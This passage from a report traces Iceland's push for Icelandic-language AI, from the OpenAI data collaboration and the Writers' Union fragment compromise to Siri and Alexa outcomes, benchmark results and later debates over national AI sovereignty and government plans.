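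They said each language community should first assess its texts, money and expertise realistically, and they did not promise that every language could follow Iceland's example. It was not yet clear whether the leading models could support all languages adequately. They still thought even a small corpus was worth collecting, both to preserve the language and to prepare for methods that would need less data.

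They thought good grammar was not enough. They cited research in which language models were more likely to choose feminine forms for certain Icelandic adjectives describing bad character traits. English adjectives have no gender, so an English test would miss this bias. Iceland was preparing to ask volunteers to help identify toxic and biased Icelandic text, as it had earlier asked people to donate voice recordings. The aim was to give the public a say in how models are aligned, rather than leave those decisions to technology companies alone.

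That would give Icelanders a limited say in alignment. Labelling offensive comments can influence what a model avoids repeating, but alignment also covers how it handles political questions, medical advice or requests to break the law. The volunteers might not be typical of Icelanders, and *The Icelandic Approach* does not mention any commitment by OpenAI to follow the volunteers' judgements.

The safety proposal was that developers should check that a model refuses to give dangerous help, such as instructions for building a bomb, in small languages as well as in English. A model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples might respond differently to the same request in Icelandic, and the developer would not notice if all its testers wrote in English. The ministry reported no test of this kind on the GPT models. Such tests become more necessary as a model's Icelandic improves, because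 the model can then explain dangerous procedures more fluently too.

### The compromise with the Writers' Union

Little Icelandic text exists in digital form, and only a small fraction of it is literary, so the programme wanted authors' manuscripts for its open collections. Authors and publishers feared that people would copy the books instead of buying them, and that language models would learn to imitate the authors' style.

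The programme and the Writers' Union of Iceland agreed on a compromise. Authors could contribute manuscripts, and the programme would break them into fragments of about 500 words, add these to the collections in random order, and leave out authors' names by default. The ministry concluded that these measures prevented anyone from recreating whole works or substantial parts of them, and stopped models from imitating particular named authors.

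The first protection is stronger than the second. Reassembling a novel from shuffled fragments would be difficult, especially among thousands of others. But a 500-word fragment is long enough to show an author's vocabulary and rhythm, and the names of well-known characters could reveal who wrote it. A model might also learn the author's style from reviews and excerpts elsewhere. The ministry's description of the agreement does not mention payment.

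The shuffling also makes the books less useful for training, because a model cannot learn from a 500-word fragment how a novelist develops a plot over 300 pages. In its invitation to data partners, OpenAI had asked particularly for long-form writing rather than "disconnected snippets". Fragments of good prose are still very useful for learning Icelandic grammar and vocabulary, though, and the programme might have had few modern books without the agreement.

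### From Reykjavík to the US Senate and Wales

OpenAI soon began to use Iceland as an example. On 3 May 2023 Jiang appeared with Linda Heimisdóttir, who became Miðeind's chief executive that month, at a conference session on GPT-4's development. According to the programme, MIT Technology Review's *New Developments in Generative AI* (2023), the session would explore how the technology was helping to preserve Icelandic.

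Less than two weeks later, on 16 May, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Alex Padilla was worried that AI companies would repeat the mistakes of social media companies, which had invested too little in moderating non-English content. He asked how OpenAI was making its models inclusive of other languages and cultures. Altman replied that the company had worked with Iceland's government to ensure that Icelandic "was included in our model", according to *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said GPT-4 already performed well in many languages, and he was excited about "custom partnerships" for very small ones. He also wanted to collect a representative set of values from around the world to help decide the limits of what the system could do.

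The example did not fully answer Senator Padilla, who had asked about fairness as well as fluency, partly on behalf of people in the United States who preferred to use a language other than English. A policy of custom partnerships would favour language communities that, like Iceland, could organise and pay for their side of the work.

Wales was better placed than most. Its government had published an action plan for Welsh language technology in 2018 and wanted a million Welsh speakers by 2050. On 25 June 2024 it announced a data partnership with OpenAI in *ChatGPT learns Welsh* (2024). The partners would build open archives of data to help researchers and improve how AI models handled Welsh. Makanju, by then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, praised the government's help in creating an open-source dataset for training language models.

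The Welsh announcement does not mention Iceland, and Jeremy Miles, the minister responsible for the Welsh language, said that his government had already shared language resources with OpenAI. OpenAI had also offered all data partners two options the previous November, one of which was open archives. The Icelandic work may have encouraged OpenAI to create that scheme, but there is no direct evidence that the Icelandic work led to the agreement with Wales. The arrangements also differed, since Wales was contributing data and its announcement described nothing like the work of Miðeind's 40 volunteers.

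## What came of the requests, late 2024 to December 2026

### Siri and the forecast of 2022

In spring 2022 Guðmundsdóttir expected Siri to understand Icelandic within 12 to 18 months, by autumn 2023 at the latest. In autumn 2026 it still did not. Apple released Siri AI, a new generation of the assistant, in mid-September 2026, at first only in English. To use it, people had to set both their device and Siri to English (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Siri AI lernt neue Sprachen*).

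In late October Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to Siri AI, which can find personal information and carry out tasks with several steps, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026). MobiFlip's *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026) lists traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese as due by the end of the year. Icelandic is in neither group.

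The number of speakers does not fully explain Apple's order of languages. Norwegian, with about five million speakers, is ahead of German, which has many times more. One likely reason is that Apple does not offer Siri AI in the European Union, where most German speakers live. Norway and Iceland are both outside the EU, so market size is a better explanation for the absence of Icelandic. Like Icelanders, people in German-speaking Switzerland have to use Siri AI in a foreign language for now, although they can still use the older Siri, which has supported German for years.

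In her 2021 letter to Tim Cook, Alfreðsdóttir had asked for Icelandic in Apple's text functions as well as its voice functions. In 2025 iPhone owners still could not switch their phone's menus to Icelandic. On 16 November 2026, All Things Nordic's *Icelandic Language Day 2026* listed AI and the operating systems of everyday devices among the language's current challenges.

Apple has not explained its decision, but Iceland's free data covered only part of the cost of adding a language.

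### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Guðmundsdóttir had made the same forecast for Alexa, and it was wrong too, as Alexa still did not support Icelandic in 2025. The newer training methods that Strom had described in Seattle made small languages easier to add, but Amazon still had to choose to add Icelandic.

In July 2022, less than two months after the visit, Meta released a free translation model covering 200 languages, including Icelandic. Meta had announced the project, called No Language Left Behind, that February, so the delegation is very unlikely to have led to it. Guðni's line in Seattle about leaving no language behind may have been a deliberate echo of the project's name. Two years later, Meta released its Llama 3.1 language models with official support for eight languages, not including Icelandic. The models could produce some Icelandic, but Meta did not vouch for its quality.

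Microsoft had the best Icelandic support of the four larger companies, and much of it was older than the trip. Besides the 2018 translation service, it had two synthetic Icelandic voices by early 2022, Guðrún and Gunnar, which developers could build into their own software. Its deal with Almannarómur dates from February 2022, so the May visit may have strengthened an existing relationship.

### How well language models handle Icelandic

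OpenAI met more of the original request than Apple or Amazon did. Icelanders can write to ChatGPT in Icelandic and get a usable answer in Icelandic. It is harder to establish how much of that ability came from the collaboration.

One of Miðeind's tests requires a model to decline an adjective and a noun in all four cases, singular and plural. For "red car" the singular forms are *rauður bíll*, *rauðan bíl*, *rauðum bíl* and *rauðs bíls*, and the model has to get both endings right each time. Another test requires it to judge whether a sentence contains a grammatical error. These are separate skills, since a model can write mostly correct Icelandic and still miss other people's mistakes.

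WikiQA-IS, the cultural benchmark by Arnardóttir and colleagues, has 2,000 questions and answers, which GPT-4 drafted from Icelandic Wikipedia articles and news stories. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, marks the tested models' answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of human judges. The test could still favour OpenAI's models slightly, because they helped write the questions and mark the answers. Proprietary models generally did better than models anyone can download.

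The GPT models' steady improvement on Miðeind's tests could be due to the Icelandic data, general improvement in the models, or both.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, allows a rough comparison with languages that had no such project. The company used Microsoft's software to translate a large set of multiple-choice exam questions into 26 languages. GPT-4 answered 85.5% correctly in English and 76.5% in Icelandic. It did better in Icelandic than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, did in English (70.1%).

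But GPT-4 scored 80.9% in Latvian, which like Icelandic has few speakers and many inflected forms, and 77.5% in Welsh, more than a year before Wales signed its agreement with OpenAI. Evidently a model could learn to understand a small language without a delegation or a team of volunteers. The comparison is less informative about writing, which the Icelandic volunteers were correcting, because a model can pick the letter of a multiple-choice answer without being able to inflect nouns. Poor machine translation could also have lowered the Icelandic score.

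### Models from companies without an agreement

By 2025 Claude and Gemini could also hold a conversation in good Icelandic, although the delegation had not visited their developers, Anthropic and Google. In November 2025 Anthropic and Iceland's education ministry announced a national pilot that gave teachers access to Claude for work such as preparing lessons. The ministry would have had little reason to choose a model that did not work well in Icelandic.

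This weakens the claim that Icelandic needed a special arrangement with OpenAI. Larger models, trained on more text in more languages, would probably have become good at Icelandic anyway, though perhaps a year or two later and with more of the errors that Miðeind's volunteers corrected.

It weakens the case for the Language Technology Programme less. If Claude or Gemini was trained on the programme's open text collections, Icelandic public money also contributed to their progress. The companies do not publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders cannot measure that contribution.

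### Katrín Jakobsdóttir's warning

Katrín Jakobsdóttir, who was prime minister when the delegation went to the United States, said in November 2025 that Icelandic could fade away within a generation as AI and English-language media changed how people read and speak. She described a radical shift in everyday use, with English gaining ground and people reading less in Icelandic. Powell (2025) reported her remarks in *Iceland's language under threat from AI*, drawing on an interview in The Guardian.

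The timescale is hard to believe if taken literally. Languages usually die when parents stop speaking them to their children. In the survey of 2017 and 2018, parents reported that the average child heard far more Icelandic than English, and a child who grows up that way will still speak Icelandic in 2080. However, the survey predates ChatGPT and did not cover how much adults read or which language they chose for work and entertainment.

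Her warning is more plausible as a prediction that Icelanders will use the language for fewer things. Better AI can help with part of that. Someone who can question a chatbot in Icelandic has less reason to switch to English, and translation software can make more foreign material available in Icelandic. But a teenager who watches English videos all day may still write to ChatGPT in English, however good its Icelandic is. The delegation had asked companies to remove a technical barrier, which could not fully counter the popularity of English-language media.

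### Whether Iceland should have its own AI

Alfreðsdóttir left office in December 2024, after losing her parliamentary seat in the November election. Logi Einarsson became minister of culture, innovation and universities in the new government. In 2022 the main question had been how to get Icelandic into foreign companies' products. Under Logi, debate turned increasingly to how far Iceland should depend on those companies.

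In an article on 25 March 2026, Logi defined AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, host and influence AI. Iceland had already gained some influence by supplying OpenAI with corrections, text and tests. It could also host AI by running models that others have released for download on computers under Icelandic control. Developing a leading model from scratch would cost far more, and Icelandic text alone would not be nearly enough to train it.

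In June Haukur Arnþórsson, a specialist in public administration, called for the state to create its own language model. In *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* ("Public data are a national resource"), Arnþórsson (2026) wrote that the authorities faced a decision that would affect society for decades. Icelanders more often use *auðlind* for fish stocks and energy, where the political argument is about who controls the resource and who profits. Unlike fish, data can be used by one person without leaving less for the next. But a state that gives data away can still become dependent if it then has to rent the finished models from abroad.

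Hafsteinn Einarsson took up Logi's definition in July in *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* ("We do not need to buy AI sovereignty from abroad"), published in Vísir. He and Haukur both favour building ability in Iceland, which OpenAI's help could not provide. OpenAI can change its prices, withdraw a model or release a later version with worse Icelandic, and Iceland has no public guarantee against any of these.

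The strongest objection to a state model is that, like Embla, it would have to compete with the assistants that come with people's phones and office software, so few people might use it even if it were excellent. A state model makes more sense for schools, hospitals and government offices, where the state chooses the software and has reasons to keep sensitive data in the country.

### The government's plans

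The government had already planned for some domestic work. The culture and innovation ministry's AI action plan, *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind 2025-2027* (Menningar-, nýsköpunar- og háskólaráðuneytið, 2025), included a national centre for AI and language technology. It also stressed using Icelandic data to develop language models and domestic products. It proposed seeking computing power and expertise through Nordic, Baltic and European partnerships.

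A grant then allowed work on an AI centre to go ahead. According to the University of Iceland, the centre will be based at Almannarómur's office in Gróska, the building where the government had invited the public in 2023 to hear about the OpenAI project. It will work on healthcare, climate research, renewable energy, manufacturing and public administration, with Icelandic and language technology as a main focus in each. Logi said the grant was a major step towards Icelanders taking full part in the AI revolution.

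In October 2026 an expert group appointed by the government went further, making 69 proposals in ten policy areas. All Things Nordic's *Iceland's AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre* (2026) gives the English title of the group's report as *AI for Good – Iceland as a Model*. Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026) lists language technology among the main subjects, along with schools, data, copyright and public-sector use of AI. Copyright had already limited the supply of good Icelandic text, as the compromise with the Writers' Union showed.

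The group wanted AI to improve quality of life, services and productivity "in Icelandic and on our own terms" (quoted in Magnússon, 2026, *Gervigreind, til góðs?*). The 2022 delegation could have asked for AI "in Icelandic" too, but "on our own terms" is a larger ambition, because a foreign company can supply good Icelandic while still deciding what the product does, what it costs and how long it stays available. The 69 measures are proposals, and the government still has to decide which to adopt and fund.
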